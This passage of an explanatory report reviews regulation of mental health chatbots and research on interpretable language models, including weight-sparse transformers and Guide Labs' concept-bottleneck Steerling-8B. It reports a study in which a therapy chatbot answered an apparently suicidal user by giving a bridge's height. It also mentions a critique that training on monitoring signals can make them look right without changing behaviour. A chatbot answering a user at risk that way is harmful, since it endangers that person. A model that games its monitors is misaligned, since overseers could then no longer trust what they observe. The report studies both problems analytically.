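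The law firm Steptoe describes UpDoc, an authorised app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin. A language model talks to the patient, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA can check the algorithm, which is the part that would do the most harm if it went wrong. Mental health chatbots are harder to divide this way because the conversation is the treatment.

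Companies can also avoid the FDA by not claiming to treat anyone. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) explains that many present their products as "general wellness" tools. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* cites industry estimates of more than 100 chatbots aimed at mental health. One of them, Talkspace's Tee, looks for signs of suicidal thinking under therapists' supervision, yet the company says the chatbot does not provide treatment.

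Some states began to regulate AI therapy apps in 2025, but *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) found that developers, policymakers and mental health advocates all thought the resulting patchwork of state rules was inadequate. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override much state regulation of AI, but it supported protections for children.

### Weighing a bad reply against a weaker service

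The worst replies from generative chatbots are ones that no clinician would have approved. Researchers at Stanford sent chatbots a message in which a user mentioned just losing a job and asked about tall bridges in New York. One chatbot made for mental health expressed sympathy and then gave a bridge's height. A scripted chatbot couldn't have done that, because nobody would have written the answer. But it could have missed the danger just as completely by classifying the message as a problem at work and starting an exercise.

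That example comes from a 2025 study, and developers have changed their products since. Talkspace trained Tee on the bridge question, so a good answer from Tee now proves very little.

Withholding a generative chatbot also deprives people of help, but how much they lose depends on what they would use instead. If they would use a scripted chatbot, they lose only the additional benefit of the generative one, which neither trial measured. The scripted alternative may be quite useful. A research institute told the FDA's advisers that self-guided digital tools help untreated people with mild or moderate depression and anxiety. A generative chatbot probably offers the most to people whose problems don't fit a script, but those people may also be harder to treat safely.

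Suppose a generative chatbot helps five more of every 100 users recover than a scripted one does, and one serious harm is as bad as 1,000 missed recoveries. The generative chatbot is then the better choice only if it causes fewer than one additional serious harm per 20,000 users, since 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, researchers would have to follow about 60,000 users without seeing any such harm. The generative version of Woebot had 81 users in its trial, and Therabot had 106, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

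No developer can run a trial of that size before release, and some depressed people would come to harm during it regardless of what they used. The advisers' plan to start with supervised patients and gradually relax the supervision is sensible because it collects this evidence while people can still intervene. But it delays access for anyone without a clinician to supervise them.

Many of those people already confide in general-purpose chatbots. Jacobson argued that the FDA should take this into account and support systems built for treatment, with expert-reviewed data and a route to human help. If strict rules drive such products off the market, some of their users will switch to chatbots not designed for therapy. But his argument depends on the specialised products being safer, and the 2025 study found that therapy chatbots did worse than general-purpose models on basic safety tests.

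## Language models with most of their weights set to zero

A scripted chatbot is readable because people wrote everything it can send. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make language models that generate their own text readable too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose weights are nearly all zero, which leaves each neuron with so few connections that a person can trace them.

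These models were designed solely to be explainable. The ones built so far are research models that complete short Python programs or simple stories, and none is used for high-stakes work.

### Training with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron takes as input every number in the list that represents its token. If that list has 2,048 numbers, and each depends on 2,048 others, about four million two-step paths lead into one neuron. With 30 connections at each step, there would be only 900. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the project's central bet as using many more neurons but giving each one only a few dozen connections.

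After each ordinary training update, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, or 16,000 in a matrix of 16 million. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts out dense and usually becomes sparser over the first half of training, which gives much better results than imposing the full limit from the start.

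Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also limited the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. In most places in the network, they kept only the largest quarter of these numbers. Limiting activations somewhat helped, but limiting them too much made the models worse without making them easier to understand.

One part of the model stayed dense, a table that shows how much each possible current token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about four million entries, but the meaning of each entry is easy to see. The table also means that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

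The training data was Python code written by two earlier OpenAI models. Of its 35 billion tokens, 10 billion were deliberately simple and repetitive, and some of the smaller experiments used only that part. Training on this kind of data made readable circuits easier to find.

### Isolating the circuit for a task

A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one task. The researchers wrote 20 tasks. In most of them, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it decides from a file's name whether the program should open the file for reading or writing. In another, it decides whether the word "in" or a colon comes next in a line that begins a loop.

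To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the trained model. Pruning leaves the weights alone and learns which nodes to keep. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention block, or a point where a block reads from or writes to a token's list of numbers. The program looks for the set of nodes that minimises

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept),

where λ determines how much a smaller circuit is worth. It fixes every other node at its average value over the training data, so that node can no longer carry information about the text at hand. Good settings for this search are hard to find, so the researchers made 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. They sometimes had to remove leftover nodes by hand.

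They then checked that each circuit could perform the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average values, and that the model did badly when they disabled the circuit.

### How the model closes a string

Python programmers can put a piece of text, called a string, in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. After `print("hello`, the model should predict a double mark. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and people can follow it from beginning to end.

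The opening quotation mark switches on one of two channels, or positions in the token's list of numbers, depending on whether it is single or double. Two neurons in the first layer combine these channels. One is active for either type of mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign records the type.

Much later in the network, an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. Attention heads compare a query from the current token with a key from each token so far, then average the tokens' values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys best match the query. In this circuit, the detector neuron supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value.

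Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1, the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at the 19 other tokens, and the value is +2 for a double mark. The opening mark's share of the attention is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19) = 0.96,

so the head outputs about +1.9. For a single mark it would output −1.9. A positive output raises the probability of a closing double mark, and a negative one raises that of a single mark.

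The researchers' description treats the query as constant. To test this, they fixed the query at one value across all kinds of Python code. This harmed the model's predictions about 18% as much as deleting the head's output did, so the description is a good but incomplete approximation.

One node in this circuit also has a clear meaning outside the task. Throughout the training data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose it because it is particularly clean, and say many other nodes are less clear.

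### Predicting a failure by reading the circuit

In another task, the model must close a list. A flat list such as `[1, 2, 3` needs one closing bracket, while `[[1, 2, 3` needs two. A reliable program would add one for every opening bracket and subtract one for every closing bracket, but the sparse model uses a shortcut.

The model marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages those marks over all the text so far. The average goes into a channel that represents how deeply the list is nested. A later head reads this channel and predicts a double bracket only if the value is high enough.

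An average falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of brackets stays the same. The following simplified version, with invented numbers, predicts a double bracket whenever the average is above 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
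| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues inferred both kinds of failure from the circuit and then produced them in the real model. Making a nested list very long led the model to predict a single bracket. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list led it to predict a double bracket.

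This is a clear case of researchers finding an error by reading a language model before the error had caused any trouble. A tester could also have tried long lists, but, as in the apartment-pricing study, reading the model gave the researchers a reason to think of trying them.

Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. So people may be able to look for errors in a readable model and then test for them in an opaque one. Nobody has yet measured how often this works. The published example concerns one task, and the researchers don't report how many other predictions they made or whether any failed.

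The explanation of the circuit is also less complete than the one for closing strings. It covers six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network, but leaves out 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without examples made for the task.

### Circuit size and capability

The third circuit they studied closely tracks whether a variable called `current` is a string or a set (an unordered collection). One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines its type. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers could describe this method, but they call the circuit only partly interpretable.

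Each of these three circuits took about one researcher-day to understand. At that rate, a person working 250 days a year would need 40 years to understand the circuits for 10,000 equally simple behaviours. The researchers expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they hope to automate the work.

Models were compared by the size of the smallest circuit that performed each task to the same standard. Circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same prediction loss on ordinary code.

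When the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, because it has more neurons to spread the computation across. More training data improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

Even a small circuit may contain nodes that do several unrelated jobs, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found some, especially in harder tasks. Some nodes also carry information in how active they are, so an explanation has to cover their exact values as well as when they switch on. The researchers acknowledge that circuit size doesn't fully capture what people mean by understanding a model.

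### Whether the circuits are faithful

A pruned circuit can be small, easy to read and good at its task even if the full model doesn't use it. Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and found several examples, described in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

He reproduced most of the original result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of his three tasks. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

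He then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a phrase with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Since pruning can find a circuit for a nonsense task, the circuit it finds for a real task may work differently from the model.

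A further experiment shows how this could mislead someone. The phrase "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". If the two names in the examples always have different genders, a circuit can get this right either by using Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The full model was right on 89% of phrases where the names had different genders and 81% of phrases where they had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second method.

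Drori pruned this model 100 times, using only phrases with names of different genders, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of those runs produced circuits that contained only the wrong method. Someone who read one of these circuits would conclude that the model fails when both people are men, although it usually succeeds.

Drori mostly set the unused nodes to zero, while the OpenAI team fixed them at their averages. He thinks averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but when he used them, even choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. He blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising.

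A commenter on his post suggests that one cause is removing many nodes at once. The program can then pick nodes whose effects happen to cancel out, which makes the remaining circuit look sufficient. The commenter proposes removing random groups of nodes, or groups chosen to make the circuit fail.

The OpenAI researchers had already conceded part of this criticism. A stricter test would swap a node's value for another that supposedly means the same thing and check that the model still performs the task. Their circuits pass that test on some tasks but not others.

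The bracket predictions are more convincing evidence than circuit size because the researchers tested them on the full model. If the circuit had been an artifact of pruning, there would have been little reason for long lists to cause exactly the predicted errors in that model. Predicting new failures seems a good check on any circuit, and Drori's wrong circuits would not have passed it.

### Reading individual weights

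A circuit explains what a weight does in only one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether people can understand single weights across all the text a model handles.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One rule was "the current word is *import* or *from*", two keywords that Python programs use to load other code.

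To score a rule, they kept the weight at zero except where the rule applied. If L₀ is the normal prediction loss, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L_r the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L_r − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, but restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001. This recovers 75% of the weight's effect, the minimum to pass. Restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that applies to every token would pass.

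Some rules passed by luck, so the researchers retested the rules on new text. The last column of the table counts only weights whose rules worked reliably across ten further samples. All percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | About 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
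| Drori's sparse story model | About 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | None | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small public model | None | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The range in the paper's abstract, 12% to 31%, matches none of the sparse models' rates in its main results. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives rates for a single new sample of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The stricter rates are lower but make the sparse models' advantage look larger.

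The pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the four models in the table always ranked in the same order. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

The method has revealed detail that a description of whole neurons would miss. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and several of its nine nonzero input weights matter for numbers of different lengths, such as those with one, two or three digits.

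Even so, a rule describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the calculation. A doctor who reads 0.70 in the diabetes network knows both. Also, about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the rules can't express, since most rules cover only a word and its immediate neighbours.

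### What sparsity costs

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. At the same price per calculation, if the dense model cost £1 million to train, the sparse one would cost £100 million to £1 billion, and each answer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much.

A model full of zeros is expensive because AI chips get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered around a matrix don't fit this pattern. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work. During training, the program also has to calculate updates for all the weights, including the zeros, to find out which zeros should become nonzero again.

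Better software could reduce the inefficiency, and the researchers list several ideas. But they don't think any chip could make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because the chip would need extra space for wiring to deliver each weight separately.

Size is a limit as well as cost. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, had 175 billion weights. So a hospital willing to pay 1,000 times the usual price still couldn't buy a readable model with the abilities of a current chatbot.

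In a short summary of the paper, Leo Gao (2025) writes that his team is unlikely ever to train leading models this way. He hopes instead for one fully readable model at about the level of GPT-3, which researchers could study to learn how such systems work in general. The paper also describes a worse possibility, in which more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

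### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

OpenAI's researchers see two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models. They could find sparse circuits in existing dense models, or develop more efficient ways to train readable models.

They attempt the first themselves, using what they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with a pair of learned translations at each layer. One turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. The training penalises inaccurate translations, as well as wrong outputs when either model takes over from the other partway through.

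They tried this on a dense model with four layers. They gave the dense and sparse models a string that began with a double quotation mark, then changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have had for a single quotation mark. When they translated this change and applied it to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

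These results suggest that the two models represent quotation marks in related ways. But each test changed only one channel, which the researchers had picked by hand, so the tests don't show that the rest of the sparse circuit matches the dense model's method. The sparse model is a post hoc explanation of the dense one, so someone has to establish that it is faithful. The researchers suggest building bridged models only for narrow, important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests, because covering everything a leading model does would cost far too much.

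A cheaper method rewrites the dense model's own weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ AB.

Each unit between A and B has only a few inputs and outputs, so researchers can switch it off and see what changes.

Yan and colleagues did this for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The replacement initially predicted text poorly, with a loss of 3.90. After they adjusted the surviving weights, the loss fell to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch.

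On two of four tasks, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch did almost no harm, so those circuits can't have been essential. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's approach because only about 68% of the weights in that comparison model were zero, and it had no limit on activations.

The adjustment also makes the replacement a slightly different model, because it trained the surviving weights to predict text without requiring the predictions to match those of the original GPT-2. The researchers have also applied the method to a model with 27 billion weights, but they replaced only one matrix in it.

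### Limiting which neurons are active

One possible way to reduce the compute needed for training is to keep the connections dense and limit how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, but only eight can be active for any one token, which pushes each neuron to specialise.

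To measure readability, they had a language model describe what a neuron responds to and then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same prediction loss. Random guessing would score 50%.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model puts a probability of 0.98 on "eat". Eleven neurons, including one that responds to a character being hungry, are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. About a fifth of it remains when those neurons are removed, so other neurons can partly replace them. Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, while each of OpenAI's covers every example of a task.

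The sparse model needed eight times as many feed-forward neurons as the dense model it matched. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. If that held for larger models, their approach would need far fewer extra neurons than setting weights to zero, but they have tested it only on models of this size.

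For now, they use their model mainly to test tools built to explain opaque models. Normally nobody knows a network's true parts, so nobody can check whether a tool has found them. In this model, researchers can compare the tool's results with the neurons themselves. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a few features. Its features matched the neurons' actual outputs with an average similarity of only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. Another tool, the transcoder, is trained to reproduce the layer's whole calculation and scored 0.71.

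## Language models that predict through named concepts

OpenAI's researchers had to search each finished model for circuits and then work out what the parts did. The company Guide Labs avoids that search by naming some of the parts before training begins. It leaves most of its network opaque but adds a layer near the end that makes the score of each possible word a sum of contributions, some from concepts with human-readable names.

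Guide Labs also claims that the performance lost to this design does not grow as models get larger. If that is right, it removes the biggest obstacle to readable language models, the extra computation that limits OpenAI's sparse models.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts through which a model's prediction must pass. Suppose a hospital wants to predict heart attacks from doctors' notes. An opaque network reads the notes and estimates how strongly they indicate chest pain (c₁), smoking (c₂) and high blood pressure (c₃). A simple formula then gives the risk:

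score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃.

If the network has missed that the patient smokes, a doctor can correct c₂ and see exactly how much the score changes. Training such a model requires labels for each example's concepts as well as its outcome.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced classifiers that predict through named concepts, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The design is harder to use for generation because no fixed list of concepts can capture everything that determines the next word. In 2024, Ismail and other researchers therefore added a second channel, whose units have no names and learn whatever the named concepts miss. A penalty limits how much this channel repeats the named concepts. The second channel protects performance, but it also lets the model bypass the concepts that people can read.

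*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) introduces bottleneck models, called CB-LLMs, for both classifying and generating text. The classifiers were about as accurate as opaque ones, and sometimes more so. For generation, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues report that the named neurons detected concepts precisely, let users control what the model wrote, and made its output safer. But in the abstract, they claim to match opaque models only in classification, so CB-LLMs are not evidence that a readable model can generate text as well as an opaque one. Madsen and colleagues add that the concept sets were narrow. The set for one collection of news stories consisted of categories such as world, sport, business and technology.

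### Making a list of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs wanted a list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights. The company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them up to about 150 or 256 tokens long. A language model attached short tags to each passage, producing 14 million different tags. A program then sorted similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 groups. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates.

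That left 33,732 concepts. Almost all are topics, but about 80 are tones of voice. The company trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label 11 billion passages.

These labels are rough. Another language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each predicted concept fitted passages kept out of the smaller model's training. The average was 2.94, where 2 means weakly related and 3 means moderately related. The labels also don't show where in a passage a concept appears, so a passage labelled "diabetes management" might mention it only in the last sentence.

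To allow for this, the training program combines the concept's activations at the masked tokens in a passage (tokens hidden for the model to predict). If k₁ to kₙ are these activations, each between 0 and 1, the estimate for the passage is

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ).

A single strong activation can bring this estimate close to 1, but so can many weak ones. With 75 masked tokens, an activation of just 0.04 at each gives an estimate of 0.95. A concept could therefore match its label without identifying the right words. Guide Labs later trained the model on about 400 million tokens with word-by-word labels, mainly to make the concepts easier to control, but this should also help them identify the right words.

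### From concepts to the next word

During training, Steerling learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in the token with the highest confidence, which need not be the leftmost. It repeats this until the block is complete, then starts the next block.

For each blank, the network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model would use h directly to score every possible token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

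h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

Each concept has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers, which the model multiplies by the concept's activation. The model has 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times as many as named ones. At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones. The residual is whatever these concepts don't reproduce.

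The last step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from individual concepts and the residual. The sentence "For her diabetes, the doctor recommended ___" serves as an example, with invented numbers and only three possible words.

| Source of the score | insulin | exercise | aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diabetes management" | 2.7 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| "Clinical tone" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
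| Unnamed concepts | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Residual | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total score | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability | 84.5% | 12.6% | 2.8% |

To get the probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For "insulin", the probability is e^4.4 / (e^4.4 + e^2.5 + e^1.0).

Suppose someone wants to suppress "diabetes management". Subtracting its whole row leaves scores of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.9, which makes "aspirin" the most likely word at 39.1%. The concept had been lowering the score for "aspirin", so removing it unintentionally raised that score. Madsen and colleagues found the same problem in the real model. When they subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely.

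They solve this by subtracting only the positive contributions. The scores become 1.7, 1.6 and 1.0, and the probabilities become 41.6%, 37.7% and 20.7%. They also push the network's earlier layers away from the unwanted concept.

"Insulin" is still narrowly the most likely word in this example, and most of its remaining score comes from the unnamed concepts. A reader can see that they contributed 1.1 but not what they represent.

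### How much of a prediction people can read

When it released the model, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) put the concept layer's share of the contributions to each token at over 84%. Madsen and colleagues later gave 88% for the finished base model and 89% for a version trained to follow instructions. But these figures count named and unnamed concepts together:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|).

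For "insulin", the named concepts contribute 3.1, the unnamed ones 1.1 and the residual 0.2, so named and unnamed concepts together have a 95% share. If the named concepts contributed 0.1 and the unnamed ones 4.1, the share would still be 95%, even though almost none of the prediction would come from concepts people can read. We therefore can't tell from the published shares how much of Steerling's output comes from named concepts.

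Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks, which supports the claim that the residual matters little. Removing the unnamed concepts would be a more useful test, because it would show how well the model works with only the parts people can read.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

To measure what the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it. Some wrote from left to right and others filled in blanks as Steerling does, a type known as diffusion models. The researchers used four computing budgets for each type of model and estimated the lowest prediction loss possible at each budget. They then fitted the curve

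loss = a × compute^(−α).

A larger α means that the loss falls faster as the budget grows.

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |

They describe the difference as a "small, fixed" offset for each type of model, and conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale.

Taken literally, the numbers favour the models with concepts even more. With each tenfold increase in compute, their loss would fall by about 2% more than that of models without concepts for left-to-right models, and by about 4% more for diffusion models. With enough compute, the models with concepts would overtake those without them.

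The researchers don't believe this themselves. They think the curves are too steep because the concept layer handicaps the smallest models, where it makes up about 89% of the weights, compared with about 4% in Steerling. As models grow, this handicap shrinks and the loss falls quickly. The explanation is plausible, but it means the experiments can't show how much the concept layer still hurts performance once the handicap is gone.

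The experiments also cover too small a range of compute. The paper describes its comparison as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the largest budget was only about 17 times the smallest for the opaque models and 31 times for the models with concepts. Steerling used 760 times as much compute as the largest opaque model in the comparison. To measure how much performance is lost by using concepts at Steerling's size, the company would have to train an opaque version with the same data and compute, which would double the training cost.

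Results from the small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72 (measured with natural logarithms), which means the model gave the correct tokens probabilities about 10% lower than expected. This shows that models with concepts improve predictably, but it doesn't compare them with opaque models.

The comparison also leaves out any disadvantage of using a diffusion model, because Guide Labs chose one partly for interpretability and then compared it with an opaque diffusion model.

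Finally, the overhead grows with the number of named concepts. Each one needs two lists of 4,096 weights, one to detect it and one to represent it, so 33,732 concepts need about 276 million. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. A million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion weights, more than all of Steerling has now, unless the company compressed them as it does the unnamed ones.

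So the small models give no sign of a growing cost, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the cost stays fixed.

The paper also claims that models become easier to understand as they grow. In the small experiments, models with more compute detected concepts more accurately and separated named from unnamed concepts more cleanly. In Steerling's main training run, however, the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the last third. Further training with a revised penalty reduced it to 1.5, but it rose to 2.9 when the company trained the model to follow instructions. A company would therefore need to measure readability again after every stage of training.

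### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size. The first column of scores is an average over seven benchmarks. The second uses six benchmarks, some of them different, so scores can't be compared across the two columns.

| Model | Base model | After training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
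| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling. Madsen and colleagues say Steerling comes within about 10% of those models' average, which is roughly right for the base models. Steerling is 11% below the average of the other six, which is 57.8, and 23% below OLMo 2, the best of them.

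The gap is much larger between the versions trained to follow instructions, which are the ones most people would use. Steerling scores 26% below the average of the other five.

These comparisons don't show how much the concept layer itself lowers Steerling's scores. The lower scores could come from less compute, and mistakes in training also contributed. During the main run, the training program gradually hid more of the text, eventually leaving the model too little context, and two benchmark scores fell. The training data also contained too little maths and code. Further training recovered much of the lost performance. Steerling did beat LLaMA 2, a model from 2023, but it had the advantage of training data filtered with methods that had improved since then.

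The comparison models date from between 2023 and early 2025, were small even then, and are far behind the leading models of 2026. On one of the benchmarks, GSM8K, the base version of Steerling solved 44% of the school maths problems, which the best models had largely mastered by 2024. The results therefore help in choosing between a readable and an opaque small model, but a hospital or bank that wants today's best performance still has no readable option.

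### Whether the concepts mean what their names suggest

Madsen and colleagues tested their labels on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine participants, who did not see the labels, wrote their own names for the lists and rated the lists for coherence. Participants thought the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27%, and were incoherent in 17%.

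Eight people then rated different names for 34 of these concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' label | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A different concept in a nearby subject area | 2.08 |

The labels did well, but the language model that wrote them had the advantage of 50 to 100 tags for each group, while the participants saw only the word lists.

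A more serious limitation is that the study tested the list of concepts, which existed before the model. A name may fit a group of passages well without describing what Steerling learned to do with the corresponding variable. To check this, the researchers found the tokens that each concept makes most likely and had another language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The final model averaged 3.8 out of 5, where 4 means the tokens mostly fit and 3 means that many are off topic.

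Even a concept that passes these checks can encode information that its label doesn't mention, a problem called concept leakage. In the paper's example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The sum would correctly show how much that variable affected each word, but the label would leave out gender. Someone checking a summary of a job application for bias might see "sports" near the top of the list and not realize that gender may have affected the summary.

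Leakage can happen because training also rewards good predictions. An activation can take any value between 0 and 1, so small differences in "sports" could carry information about gender if that helped to predict the text. To prevent this, training begins by replacing the model's own activations with the correct labels, which carry no extra information. But users won't have those labels, so the model must eventually rely on its own activations. Guide Labs reduced the share of activations it replaced to half during the main run and to zero in the next stage. The penalty for overlap between named and unnamed concepts can't detect gender information hidden inside "sports" either.

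In a forum post with the same title as the company's announcement, *Steerling-8B*, the writer objects more broadly that the design is "an obvious example of The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals people use to monitor it. Training can then make the signals look right without changing how the model behaves. The writer suspects that the concepts might have no causal effect on the model's decisions.

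The objection is wrong about the final step, because the score is the sum of the contributions, so removing one changes the score. Anyone can confirm this with the released model. The objection is much stronger if it concerns what the concepts mean. Training rewards activations that match the labels, but the resulting variable could match them on most text while also doing something else. Madsen and colleagues also separate these questions. They require an explanation to give a variable's true effect and to describe the variable accurately, but their design guarantees only the effect.

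They also argue that a fixed list of concepts reduces the Rashomon problem, in which equally good models have different explanations. Every version of Steerling would have to use the same concepts, so their explanations would be easier to compare. But two versions' explanations of the same sentence could still be based on different concepts from the list, and the list would not show which explanation to trust.

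### What remains hidden below the concepts

Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A reader can see that "diabetes management" was active, but not how the layers below produced that activation. Suppose a patient's notes say "no history of diabetes" and the model fails to account for the "no". The sum would show a large contribution from diabetes, and every figure in it would be correct. Leonelli's proposed benefits system has the same weakness.

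Guide Labs offers another method for tracing an output back to the prompt. It measures how an output word's score changes as each word in the prompt gradually turns into a blank. A blank would be unfamiliar to most language models, so their response to it would mean little. Steerling was trained on many blanks, which makes the comparison more sensible. However, the method also uses mixtures partway between a word and a blank. The paper describes these as states the model was trained on, but the training it describes uses only whole words and whole blanks.

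The method would probably show that "diabetes" mattered in the patient's notes. It still would not explain why the model overlooked the "no".

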